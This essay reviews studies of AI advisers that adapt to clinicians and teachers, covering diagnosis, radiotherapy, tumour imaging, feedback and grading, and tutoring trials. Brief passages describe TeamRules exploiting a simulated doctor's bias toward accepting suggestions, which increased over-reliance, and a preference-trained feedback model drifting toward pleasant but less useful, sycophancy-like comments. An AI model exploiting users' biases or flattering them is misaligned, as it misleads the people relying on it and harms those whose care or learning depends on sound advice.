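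In one simulation, TeamRules fitted its advice to a doctor who diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women, and who was 97.5% confident about both. Diagnoses of women accounted for 65% of its contradictions, although the accuracy figures imply that women were only about 8% of the patients. It also favoured rules with high confidence, because this doctor would ignore less confident ones. As a result, the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept its advice about women as the standard adviser's. The poster *Why We Need Personalized AI-Advisors for Biased Human Decision-Makers*, by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, presents fitting advice in this way as a means of making care fairer, since the patients a doctor serves worst have the most to gain.

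Another simulated doctor often missed heart disease in younger patients. The researchers counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm and did not penalize disagreements. The table shows their published results converted to errors per 100 patients.

| Per 100 patients | Simulated doctor alone | With standard adviser | With TeamRules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed heart disease | 10.3 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
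| False alarms | 2.3 | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| All wrong diagnoses | 12.6 | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Loss, counting each miss three times | 33 | 33 | 21 |

TeamRules reduced the loss by more than a third, but the doctor made more wrong diagnoses with it than alone. When it contradicted the doctor, it was wrong about two thirds of the time. It is still worth using if a missed case is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems reasonable for heart disease. However, much of the gain came with over-reliance. The researchers had made this doctor more willing to accept a suggestion of disease than an all-clear, and TeamRules exploited that bias.

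These results show that the method works if clinicians behave as the simulation assumes. The simulated doctors accepted or rejected advice according to a formula with two main inputs, their own confidence and the AI's, and TeamRules used the same two inputs to predict their behaviour. When the researchers made those predictions less accurate, the benefit shrank. In half of the main tests, the simulated expert was always right on the cases hardest for an AI and right only 60% of the time on the rest. In practice, clinicians' errors overlap much more with an AI's, as they did among the endoscopists described earlier.

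Collecting the data would also be a burden, because the heart disease tests used 505 patients for training, and a real clinician would need to have judged a similar number, with her confidence recorded each time. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend trying the adviser on more practice cases before using it, and dropping it for any expert it does not help. They leave tests with real experts to future work.

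### Why real clinicians accept or reject advice

Real clinicians' responses are harder to predict from two confidence scores. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked physicians and residents at two US institutions to choose a radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment. The clinicians chose first alone and then with advice from ARCliDS, software that predicts how well each dose would control the tumour and how likely it is to cause complications. Nine clinicians each chose doses for eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians each chose doses for nine liver cancer patients.

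In radiation oncology, "adaptive" describes the treatment. *Artificial intelligence for response prediction and personalisation in radiation oncology* uses the term for radiotherapy that accounts for changes in the patient's anatomy during treatment. ARCliDS adjusted its advice to each patient's response but not to the clinician, so it is a fixed assistant. The study shows what an assistant that adapts to clinicians would have to learn.

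The clinicians changed 57% of their lung doses and 47% of their liver doses after seeing the advice, mostly in the direction it recommended. But individual clinicians changed anywhere from 0% to 100% of their lung doses. One who never changed a lung dose explained that several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising it. This clinician was open to advice on liver cancer, and cut one patient's dose from 7 to 4 units per session when the AI recommended 4.2. An adviser that had learned this clinician's habits from the lung cases would have been wrong about how they respond to advice on liver cases.

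The AI might also have learned the wrong lesson from the lung cases themselves. A system that records only acceptance and rejection would learn that this clinician resists higher doses, and would either stop recommending them or state them more confidently. Neither response addresses the clinician's objection, which was about evidence. The AI should change its advice for everyone if the trials apply to these patients, and otherwise explain why they don't.

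Asking clinicians how much they trust the AI would not have solved the problem. Trust ratings rose with agreement overall, but another clinician who never changed a lung dose gave the AI the highest possible rating for every patient.

The clinicians also looked at the predictions behind the recommendation. For liver cancer, these suggested that almost any dose would control the tumour, and three quarters of the dose changes were reductions. But the software had little evidence of what happens when a dose is too low, because treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 patients in the liver data.

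Nobody knows whether the changes would have helped, because these patients had already been treated and no record shows how they would have done on another dose. Niraula and colleagues therefore scored each dose using predictions from the same model that gave the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher scores for tumour control without complications. The changed doses scored better by an average of only 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer.

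Another option is to adapt the manner of the advice to each clinician. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians the same tool, which charts a patient's risk over time and shows what is driving it. Senior clinicians searched the data for reasons to doubt the AI, while junior ones used the tool to organise their own analysis. The researchers also cite work by Calisto and colleagues in which juniors did better with assertive advice and experts preferred suggestions. The tool reduced mental workload and made clinicians more confident, but they were about as accurate as without it. Satisfaction and confidence are therefore poor goals for an assistant that adapts its manner, since both can rise without better decisions.

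### Radiologists and an AI helping each other

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, studied how an AI can help clinicians, as most studies do, but also how clinicians can help an AI. Radiologists often inject a contrast dye to make parts of a brain tumour light up on a scan. The task was to predict from scans taken without the dye whether any part of the tumour would light up. Such predictions could spare some patients the injection.

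Eleven consultant radiologists from six London hospitals, with 5 to 20 years of experience, each judged 100 patients, half of whom had a tumour that lit up. They judged every case alone, then again within the same week with the AI's prediction. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients whose tumours lit up and those whose tumours did not.

| | Alone | With the other's input |
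|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| AI | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Eight radiologists became more accurate with the AI, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The average time per case fell from 46 to 31 seconds. The radiologists also became more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their wrong ones. But they always read the scans unaided first, because the researchers worried that they would otherwise remember the AI's predictions. Some of the improvement, especially the time saved, may come from seeing the same scans twice.

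The AI's gain came from a later calculation, in which the researchers blended the radiologists' recorded answers and confidence ratings into the AI's predictions where the AI was unsure. They chose the weights on some cases and tested them on others. The blend produced fewer false alarms but missed slightly more tumours that did light up. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about 19 more correct answers in 1,100 readings, but the margins of error with and without the radiologists' input overlap widely.

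Radiologists who saw the AI's advice and made the final decision still scored 8 points below the AI alone. The best results came from a formula that made the decision using the radiologist's judgment as one input. This may be a good way to use a radiologist's knowledge, but it is no longer a joint decision.

Nor did either side learn from the other over time. The AI stayed the same from case to case, and the formula did not keep a record of which radiologists were right about which tumours. The two sides exchanged opinions within each case, but the study did not test whether earlier exchanges made later ones better.

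An adaptive assistant might help experienced radiologists most. With the AI, more experienced radiologists were significantly more accurate than less experienced ones, whereas without it the relationship was weaker and could have been due to chance. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that experience may predict who benefits when the task is hard, unlike in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier. This is only a hypothesis, because the study had eleven participants and correlated experience with final accuracy instead of improvement.

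### Learning a clinician's style

An assistant can also learn to imitate a particular clinician's work. *PSA-Net* (Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) did this for planning radiotherapy after prostate cancer surgery. Once surgeons have removed the prostate, a physician outlines the area where radiation should kill any remaining cancer cells. The tumour is gone and stray cells are too small to see on a scan, so the physician relies on guidelines, anatomy and judgement.

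The researchers first checked whether physicians have personal outlining styles. They trained a model on outlines from four experienced physicians at one Texas hospital, who all followed the same guideline. Given a new scan and outline, the model identified the right physician 87% of the time.

They then built a network with one shared part, which learns from all patients to interpret the scan, and a separate output for each physician, which learns only from that physician's cases. The shared part matters because each physician has few cases. Models trained on a single physician's outlines did worse than a general model trained on everyone's, and the shared network did better than both.

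The measure was the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes and expressed as a percentage. Identical outlines score 100.

| Physician | General model | Fitted to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| 3 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 87.7 |

The improvement was large for one physician, modest for two and negligible for another. Differences between hospitals were much bigger. The Texas model scored about 70 on outlines from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, although both hospitals used the same guideline. After the researchers adapted it to one Mayo physician, it scored 87.7. A hospital buying such a tool may benefit more from adapting it to local practice than from fitting it to each doctor.

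These scores measure how closely the AI's outline resembles the physician's own, so they aren't evidence that treatment improved. A perfect copy would score 100 even if the physician had outlined the wrong area. The likely benefit is less editing. In the group's earlier work, most of the corrections physicians wanted were stylistic, and they clearly preferred the AI's outlines to those of other physicians. But Balagopal and colleagues did not measure editing time in this study. Residents usually drew the first version of the Texas outlines, and all the senior physicians reviewed them, so what appears to be one physician's style may partly be the team's.

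The same issue applies to AI scribes. A separate layer could learn from the personal edits that Jeong and colleagues filtered out, and save the clinician some typing. This would improve her decisions only indirectly, by leaving her more time or making an important finding easier to spot. Counting the edits avoided would not show whether either had happened.

### When good clinicians disagree

Copying a clinician's style makes sense only if the style is legitimate. Balagopal and colleagues cite a study by Symon and colleagues in which five oncologists outlined the treatment area for the same eight patients. The volumes ranged from 39 to 53 cubic centimetres for the patient they agreed on most, and from 16 to 69 for the patient they agreed on least. A fourfold difference seems too large to be a matter of taste. The smallest outline may leave cancer cells untreated, or the largest may needlessly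 expose healthy bladder and bowel to radiation, and clinicians can't tell from the scan which is true.

A consistent habit can still be a mistake, as it was for the simulated doctor who misdiagnosed 40% of women. A system that learns style would copy that pattern, while TeamRules would try to correct it, even if both had the same records of the doctor's behaviour. TeamRules can do this because it also has the correct diagnoses, but nobody has a correct answer for an outline around invisible cells.

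Balagopal and colleagues instead compared outcomes among 199 patients of the four physicians. Over a median follow-up of 4.3 years, they found no significant difference in recurrence or serious side effects. They concluded that experienced physicians who stay within the guidelines may reasonably keep their own styles, and that an AI should not copy inexperienced physicians.

This is a sensible working rule, but the outcome data do little to support it. Only 37 patients had a recurrence, and patients differed between physicians in ways that affect recurrence. Four of the five patients with serious bowel complications were treated by the same physician, which may or may not be due to chance. A study would need roughly 900 patients per physician to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recurrence rates of 15% and 20%, but this one had between 21 and 76. Balagopal and colleagues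 call the analysis preliminary.

A single hospital will rarely see enough patients to settle such a question, so the decision has to be made without proof. Leaving it to each clinician is simplest, but clinicians are the least likely to notice their own consistent errors. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* proposes that when several outlines are plausible, the system should show the disagreement, ask a specific question or send the case to other experts. The system would also reuse a clinician's correction on later patients only if other readers independently made the same one. This guards against one person's mistakes but may discard a good idea that colleagues have not yet adopted.

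Making everyone agree also has drawbacks. Fixed advice already increased agreement between doctors in both the radiotherapy and brain tumour studies, although it remained low in the radiotherapy study. More agreement is good if the AI is right, but if every physician adopts the same outline, researchers can no longer compare how patients fare under different outlines, and a shared mistake becomes harder to discover.

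Some of these choices also belong to the patient. A higher dose may control the tumour better but cause more complications, and two patients with the same scan may reasonably want different things. An assistant that learns a doctor's preferred balance would apply it to both. Balagopal and colleagues suggest showing the physician her usual outline alongside the ones her colleagues would probably draw, so that she can see where her judgement is unusual before she treats anyone. This could be a better use of their network's physician-specific outputs.

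## Does learning teachers' preferences improve feedback and grading?

Copying a teacher's way of commenting is less risky than copying a physician's outlines, which may contain an error that nobody can see. There are many good ways to comment on a student's work, and the teacher is entitled to choose among them. The fullest attempt to learn a teacher's way of commenting so far was in the Stanford probability course.

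Teaching assistants saw two drafts, one from a model that Woodrow and colleagues kept retraining on the staff's choices and one from GPT-4o, which they did not retrain. The retrained model was a small version of Meta's Llama that they had trained on comments from past courses before the first assignment. GPT-4o also listed the main points about each student's work, and the retrained model wrote its comment from that list. On average, the staff's choices produced about 1,400 training examples per assignment, which took seven hours to train on. The drafts were used only for comments, not grades.

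### How a choice changes the model

The training method, direct preference optimisation, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts by supposing that each comment *y* on a student answer *x* has a hidden reward r(*x*, *y*), which measures how good the comment is. The ideal model would earn high rewards without straying too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the probability that this ideal model would write a particular comment:

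π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp( r(*x*, *y*) / β ) / Z(*x*).

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, β sets the penalty for departing from it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(π / π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the student's answer. That term is the same for both comments, so it cancels when they are compared. The method can therefore use the change in a comment's probability since training began in place of its reward, without a reward model.

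For one pair of comments, the standard loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] ),

where σ again converts a number into a probability. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen draft and −1 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as before training to write the chosen draft, and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were 0. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.85.

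Woodrow and colleagues omit the minus sign from their training formula, so minimising it as printed would teach the model to write the comments that staff rejected. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they trained the model with a standard software package and staff came to like its comments more.

The loss has no term for whether a comment is correct or why someone chose it. A teaching assistant who picks a draft for its warmth produces the same kind of training pair as one who picks it because the other draft contains a mistake. Edits can be more informative. If a teaching assistant corrects one number in a draft, that number is the only difference between the two texts. But when she writes her own comment, it will differ from the drafts in length, tone and content, and the training data won't show which difference mattered to her.

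### What the course staff preferred

In the blind comparison, the ten course staff compared the retrained model's comments with GPT-4o's on student work that the retrained model had not seen. They preferred the retrained model's comment in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in 3.0%. The difference is statistically significant, but GPT-4o is now an old model.

This compares an adaptive assistant with a fixed one, but the retrained model had also learned from the course's old comments. Nearly all of its improvement seems to have come from learning preferences rather than from those comments. When staff rated how insightful the models' comments were on a scale from 1 to 5, the retrained model scored 3.13, an earlier version trained only on the old comments scored 2.82, and GPT-4o scored 2.79. However, the evaluators never compared the two versions of the model side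 by side.

Evaluators who preferred the retrained model found its comments more specific and encouraging, while those who preferred GPT-4o found its comments clearer and more concise. The evaluators belonged to the same teaching team whose choices had trained the model, so they were well placed to judge whether it had learned the team's preferences. Their judgments don't show whether those preferences are good for students.

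The automated judge scored the retrained model 0.99 out of 1 for positive tone, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o. For suggesting improvements, the retrained model scored only 0.16, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for the staff's own comments. Someone grading hundreds of answers may notice a harsh tone more readily than a missing suggestion. If so, her choices would train the model to be pleasant at the expense of being useful, a problem similar to sycophancy but milder. However, the scoring method was designed for wrong answers, and many of the students' answers in this course were right and may have needed no suggestions.

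### No steady rise in the classroom

If the assistant was learning what staff wanted, staff should have used more of its drafts over time. The table shows whose comments staff chose in each "generation", which means one assignment and the model version used for it. The table omits generation 4, when a bug hid the students' equations from the models and preference data came from only two problems.

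| Share of comments | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 12.5% | 29.7% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Both AI models | 28.8% | 50.8% | 31.1% | 41.3% |
| Staff's own | 71.2% | 49.2% | 68.9% | 58.7% |

In generation 1, the model had learned only from old comments. The share of AI drafts rose sharply in generation 2, after the first round of preference training, then fell back in generation 3 and later partly recovered. Staff wrote most comments themselves in every generation except the second. The published shares have no separate category for edited drafts, so some comments counted as the staff's own may have started as AI drafts.

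Several things changed along with the model. Every assignment had new problems, and a single teaching assistant graded each problem, so one person who liked writing her own comments could lower the AI's share considerably. The drop in generation 3 also came at the start of the second course offering. A new team may have had different preferences from the one that trained the model, or the problems may have been harder to comment on.

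A fairer measure is the retrained model's share of the cases in which staff chose one of the two AI drafts, because both drafts were about the same student's answer and the same person chose between them. That share was 43% in generation 1, then 58%, 52% and 67% in the next three. These results are more encouraging, but the rise is still uneven and four generations are too few to establish a trend. Woodrow and colleagues did not measure student learning.

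### What does an unedited draft mean?

In a larger group of 117 teachers, 77.8% of AI feedback drafts were accepted unchanged, and 57 of the teachers never edited one. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 drafts that these teachers received on Tutoria, a platform for commenting on short written answers. Many of the teachers were Brazilian, and the subjects included high school chemistry and introductory computer science. The assistant did not adapt to the teachers.

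The drafts may simply have been good. Before the AI wrote anything, the teacher marked the student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, so each draft started from the teacher's verdict. When teachers edited a draft, they mostly shortened it, from 48 words to 41 on average, and kept most of its meaning. Some edits were more serious. One teacher replaced congratulations on a correct answer with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer."

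But the teachers may also have barely read the drafts. Half of them edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, while the most active tenth edited about two thirds or more. The quality of the drafts probably didn't vary that much, even though the teachers taught different classes. The number who never edited is weaker evidence than it looks, because teachers reviewed only 11.5 drafts on average and many must have reviewed far fewer. A teacher who usually edits one draft in five but reviewed only three would have about an even chance of editing none.

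The acceptance rate doesn't show whether teachers catch the mistakes in drafts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a mistake. Careful teachers might correct all 100 and shorten another 120, while careless ones might shorten 220 sound drafts and miss every mistake. In both cases, 78% of the drafts go out unchanged. Borchers and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, since a teacher may be short of time. The same ambiguity matters for any assistant that learns from acceptance.

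To find out whether teachers accepted drafts because the drafts were good or because they read them carelessly, researchers could ask independent experts to check a sample of the accepted drafts without knowing what the teachers did. They could also give the same drafts to several teachers. If frequent editors corrected factual mistakes in drafts that others had accepted, careless reading would be the better explanation. If they only changed the style, the drafts were probably sound. Planting mistakes in practice drafts would most directly measure how carefully teachers read, as it did in the trials with physicians.

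*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 11 economics teaching assistants used a fixed system called FeedbackWriter. For each item on the marking scheme, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, judged whether they met the requirement and drafted a comment. The comment box stayed empty until the teaching assistant added something. The teaching assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed the rest.

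An expert also checked 2,100 judgements that GPT-4o had made in the same way, and agreed with 84.6%. The expert would therefore have changed about 15 in 100, while the teaching assistants changed about 11. If the expert's sample was typical, the teaching assistants left at least 4 in 100 judgements in place that the expert would have reversed, though some of these could be fair differences of opinion. The teaching assistants seem to have checked the AI's work seriously but imperfectly. They had top grades in the course and a semester of training in giving feedback, and they were paid to take part, so busy schoolteachers may check less.

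### Grading depends on unwritten rules

A grade must be both acceptable to the person who gives it and consistent with other grades. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) first asked five primary school mathematics teachers in Singapore to think aloud while marking an unfamiliar question. The teachers recalled the official guidelines, turned them into a marking scheme, marked independently and then settled disagreements by citing the rules.

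Teachers could disagree even when they gave the same mark. One teacher took off a mark for missing units, while another took it off for both the missing units and an error in notation. The first teacher then gave full marks to a second answer that had correct units but the same notation error, and a senior teacher ruled that this was wrong. An assistant that learned only from the marks could not have detected the difference before that second answer.

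Uma and colleagues built a grading system, TC-MAG, that follows the same steps. Separate AI agents find the relevant guidelines, write the marking scheme, mark the answer twice independently, and resolve any conflict. A final check labels the system's confidence as high or low, so teachers can concentrate on doubtful cases. The system copies how teachers in general work, so it is a fixed assistant.

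On 2,000 primary school answers, the AI's agreement with marks teachers had settled on after review was 0.968 for one-mark questions and 0.936 for longer ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.063 higher than individual teachers but only 0.012 higher than the strongest rival AI. Imitating teachers' steps therefore added little accuracy, though it may make the marks easier to check. In a separate study with 14 teachers, the confidence label and the form of the explanation affected whether they were willing to leave the grading to the system.

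Those questions came with detailed written guidelines. AI does worse where the rules are mostly in the graders' heads. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants and an AI grade the same 30 answers to a five-part proof problem at Princeton. The two groups of assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time. The AI agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, its agreement with either group fell to 33%.

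The AI, o3-mini, often found real mistakes but took off more marks for them than the instructor did. It also took marks off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip, and for solving the problem differently from the instructor. o3-mini is a small, older model, and a current one would probably find mistakes more reliably. But even a better model would need to be told which steps this particular course lets students skip, or learn this from past grading. An adaptive assistant could usefully learn this sort of preference.

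The AI's comments fared better than its grades. Thirteen other teaching assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them. In the 81 cases where both groups of graders had also commented, the teaching assistants ranked the AI's comment first 28 times, more often than either group's. When neither group had commented, usually because the answer needed little comment, the teaching assistants slightly preferred to write their own. They complained that the AI wrote too much about largely correct work, and teachers on Tutoria tended to cut the same kind of text.

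An instructor can also teach an assistant her standards without retraining it. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for grading project reports in which the instructor first chooses the criteria and the AI gives provisional grades. She then picks a few reports as benchmarks, and the AI regrades the others by comparing them with these. The researchers found that this made grading more efficient and more consistent. CoGrader adapts to a single instructor within one round of grading, which the Stanford method can't do. However, the provisional grades help her choose the benchmarks, so they can affect the standard the AI later applies.

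### Do models give the same mix of feedback as teachers?

An AI may not follow a teacher's approach even when given a description of it. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) sorted teachers' comments from three university writing courses into seven types, such as praising, pointing out mistakes and asking for more detail. They then had six models, most of them fairly old, comment on the same student paragraphs.

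None of the models matched the teachers' mix of comment types. For three of them, over half of the comments were requests for more detail. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, came closest. Giving the models definitions of the seven types, with or without examples, moved most of them further from the teachers' mix.

The instructor and the models differed most clearly in their use of praise. In the composition course, praise made up 27% of the instructor's comments on first drafts, 38% on revised drafts and 85% on final drafts. The models almost never gave any, at any stage. The instructor presumably shifted toward praise because a student can still act on criticism of a first draft but has little use for it once the essay is finished. Each model had information about the draft's stage and the student's earlier feedback, so a lack of context alone does not explain the difference.

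This comparison over time involved only one instructor, and another might praise much less. A different mix of comments also isn't necessarily worse for students. Still, the comparison suggests why learning from a teacher's choices might work where instructions fail, since few teachers could say in advance what share of their comments should be praise. The Stanford results also suggest a risk that a model trained on staff choices will learn to praise without learning when to stop.

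### What happens to the students?

The Michigan experiment is the best test of whether AI-assisted comments help students do better work. Each of the 354 students wrote two essays, received comments on each first draft and then revised it. The teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter for one essay and, for the other, the same screen, marking scheme and collection of past comments without the AI. Lu and colleagues randomly chose which teaching assistants started with the AI, then swapped the groups for the second essay.

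When teaching assistants used the AI tool FeedbackWriter, essay scores rose from an average of 47% to 69% between drafts, compared with a rise from 50% to 67% without it. After adjustment, final drafts scored about 5 points higher with the AI. The researchers estimated the effect at half a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. The teaching assistants also wrote more comments with the AI, about 15 per first draft on the second essay compared with 7.5 without it, and spent about the same time grading.

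However, GPT-4o produced the scores using the same procedure that had told the teaching assistants what was missing from each essay, so students who followed those comments made revisions tailored to the procedure that would score them. The expert's 84.6% agreement shows that GPT-4o's judgments were reasonable, but agreement on a random sample of essays doesn't rule out a bias in favour of one group. Blind human scores for both groups' final drafts would be more convincing.

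Scores on a test taken after the revisions did not differ significantly, and the adjusted estimate was 0.7 points lower with the AI. The people grading the test did not know which comments each student had received. The analysis also adjusted for the quality of the final draft, which could hide any learning that came from revising better, but the published figures imply that such learning added less than half a point. The study is evidence of better essays, which may not mean better learning, although Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes it as evidence of better learning. Lu and colleagues suggest that students had too little practice on each concept for the test to show a difference.

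AI can also help during teaching. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 783 tutors taught mathematics by online chat to about 1,000 US pupils from schools serving low-income families. For about seven weeks in 2024, a randomly chosen half of the tutors had a button that suggested three replies to a pupil's mistake. They could use one, edit it or ask for a different teaching strategy. The suggestions reflected the reasoning of experienced teachers and the conversation so far, but the tool did not learn from the tutors' choices.

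Pupils passed a short test at the end of the session 66% of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62% if not. For pupils of lower-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, while the benefit was smaller for tutors who were already good. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave vague encouragement, which may explain the gain. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's age and had to simplify them. An assistant that learned from those edits might have stopped making that mistake.

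The end-of-session test is weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Wang and colleagues did not design the trial to measure effects on year-end exams, but they estimate that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil up by about one percentile. The gain is small, but the tool would cost only about $20 per tutor per year.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a smaller British trial with 17 experienced tutors and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a tutor who approved, edited or replaced each message it wrote. LearnLM was not updated during the trial and had no record of the pupil's earlier sessions. One tutor missed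 being able to greet returning pupils as people they already knew.

Pupils corrected their original mistake 93% of the time with supervised AI and 91% with a human tutor. On the first question of the next topic, they were right 66.2% of the time after supervised AI and 60.7% after a human tutor. The 95% interval for that 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so the AI may have been no better than the human tutors, or slightly worse. Eedi's *Launched* calls the first trial's findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a second trial.

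Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages without changes, which is close to the acceptance rate on Tutoria. The researchers report five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but tutors rechecked only the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten. The count therefore leaves out any errors they missed in the 2,691 messages they had approved. Tutors made 44% of their edits to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on.

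The table shows which of these systems adapted to the teacher.

| System | Adapted to the teacher? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford model, Woodrow and colleagues | Yes, to the course staff | Staff preferred its comments to GPT-4o's |
| CoGrader | Yes, to the instructor's criteria and benchmarks | More efficient and consistent grading |
| Tutoria, Borchers and colleagues | No | Teachers accepted 77.8% of drafts unchanged |
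| TC-MAG, Uma and colleagues | No | Agreed with reviewed marks better than teachers did |
| FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues | No | Better revisions, no difference on a later test |
| Tutor CoPilot, Wang and colleagues | No | Pass rate at end of session up from 62% to 66% |
| LearnLM on Eedi | No | Possible gain on the next topic |

All the measured benefits to students come from fixed assistants. Learning teachers' preferences made comments more appealing to teachers, but nobody has yet shown that it helps students more than a good fixed assistant would. It might, if teachers know things about their students that the AI doesn't. It could also make the assistant less useful. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, the assistant helped most by getting weaker tutors to do something they would not otherwise have done. If it had learned from those tutors' choices, it might have ended up suggesting vague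 encouragement instead.

The trials in the table also don't compare the teacher and AI together with the AI alone. That comparison matters more as AI tutors improve. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, gained as much from AI tutors working alone as from human tutors on live video calls, but it did not test the two together. Lu and colleagues cite two studies of middle school mathematics in which human tutors working with AI did better than AI alone, so how much a human tutor adds may depend on the pupils' age and how much encouragement they need.

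The second Eedi trial tests a form of adaptation, but it will not settle these questions. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a plan to assign 1,200 pupils to standard help without a tutor, a human tutor, or one of two supervised AI tutors. One AI tutor will know only about the current question, while the other will also know the pupil's past results and misconceptions. Pupils will keep the same kind of help for a school term and take an independent mathematics test before and after. The AI will adapt to the pupil, not to the supervising tutor. The trial could also miss a modest benefit from knowing the pupil's history, since it has only a 59% chance of detecting a 0.1 standard deviation increase in scores.

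## Do experts and assistants get better together over time?

A pair can improve because the assistant learns about the expert, because the expert learns when the assistant is right, or because each adjusts to the other. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 used designs in which neither the AI nor the people adapted. The AI adapted to people in 8, people adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in 7. The reviewers chose works to cover as many ways of adapting as possible, so mutual adaptation may be even rarer in the field as a whole.

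### Studies in which both sides adapt

Moghaddam and Alipour cite five examples of mutual adaptation, none of which involves clinicians or teachers. One is a theory of how people and AI influence each other across whole societies, and another is a catalogue of patterns in how people and robots learn to work together. SIL, a robot system, tracks what it and its user seem to believe and asks for clarification when an instruction is unclear. In work by Tessler and colleagues (2024), an AI drafted statements that a divided group might accept, and both the drafts and the members' positions shifted over several rounds. The AI did better than human mediators, but it was meant to produce agreement, and a group can agree on a wrong decision.

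The example closest to expert work is *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2026), in which Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues designed a way for an expert and a machine to classify messages together. The design draws on theories of how people learn from each other, and the expert and the machine each teach the other. They argue that continual human involvement can limit the machine's bias and keep its performance from deteriorating, while the expert goes on learning from patterns the machine finds. In the Stanford course, by contrast, the staff's choices trained the model, but nothing in the process was meant to teach the staff. A clinical version of the reciprocal design might ask a doctor why she rejected a suggestion, then show her past cases in which that reason turned out to be wrong.

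*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) lists 77 reports on the subject. Its introduction cites three works for the claim that AI in fields such as healthcare and education adapts to experts, "helping teams to co-evolve and improve over time". Many of the listed studies are outside healthcare and education, such as those involving a robot waiter, a table that a person and a robot carry together, or a marble maze game with two participants. There is still little evidence for the claim among clinicians and teachers.

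Pairs can also get worse as people adapt to the AI. Moghaddam and Alipour cite work by Fügener and colleagues suggesting that repeated exposure to AI advice can cause people to lose knowledge that the AI doesn't have. The expert's errors then overlap more with the AI's, which reduces the best performance the pair can achieve.

### Eleven weeks in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from medicine comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares 57 clinicians who had an assistant called AI Consult with 49 who did not, across 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it showed a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda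 and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it.

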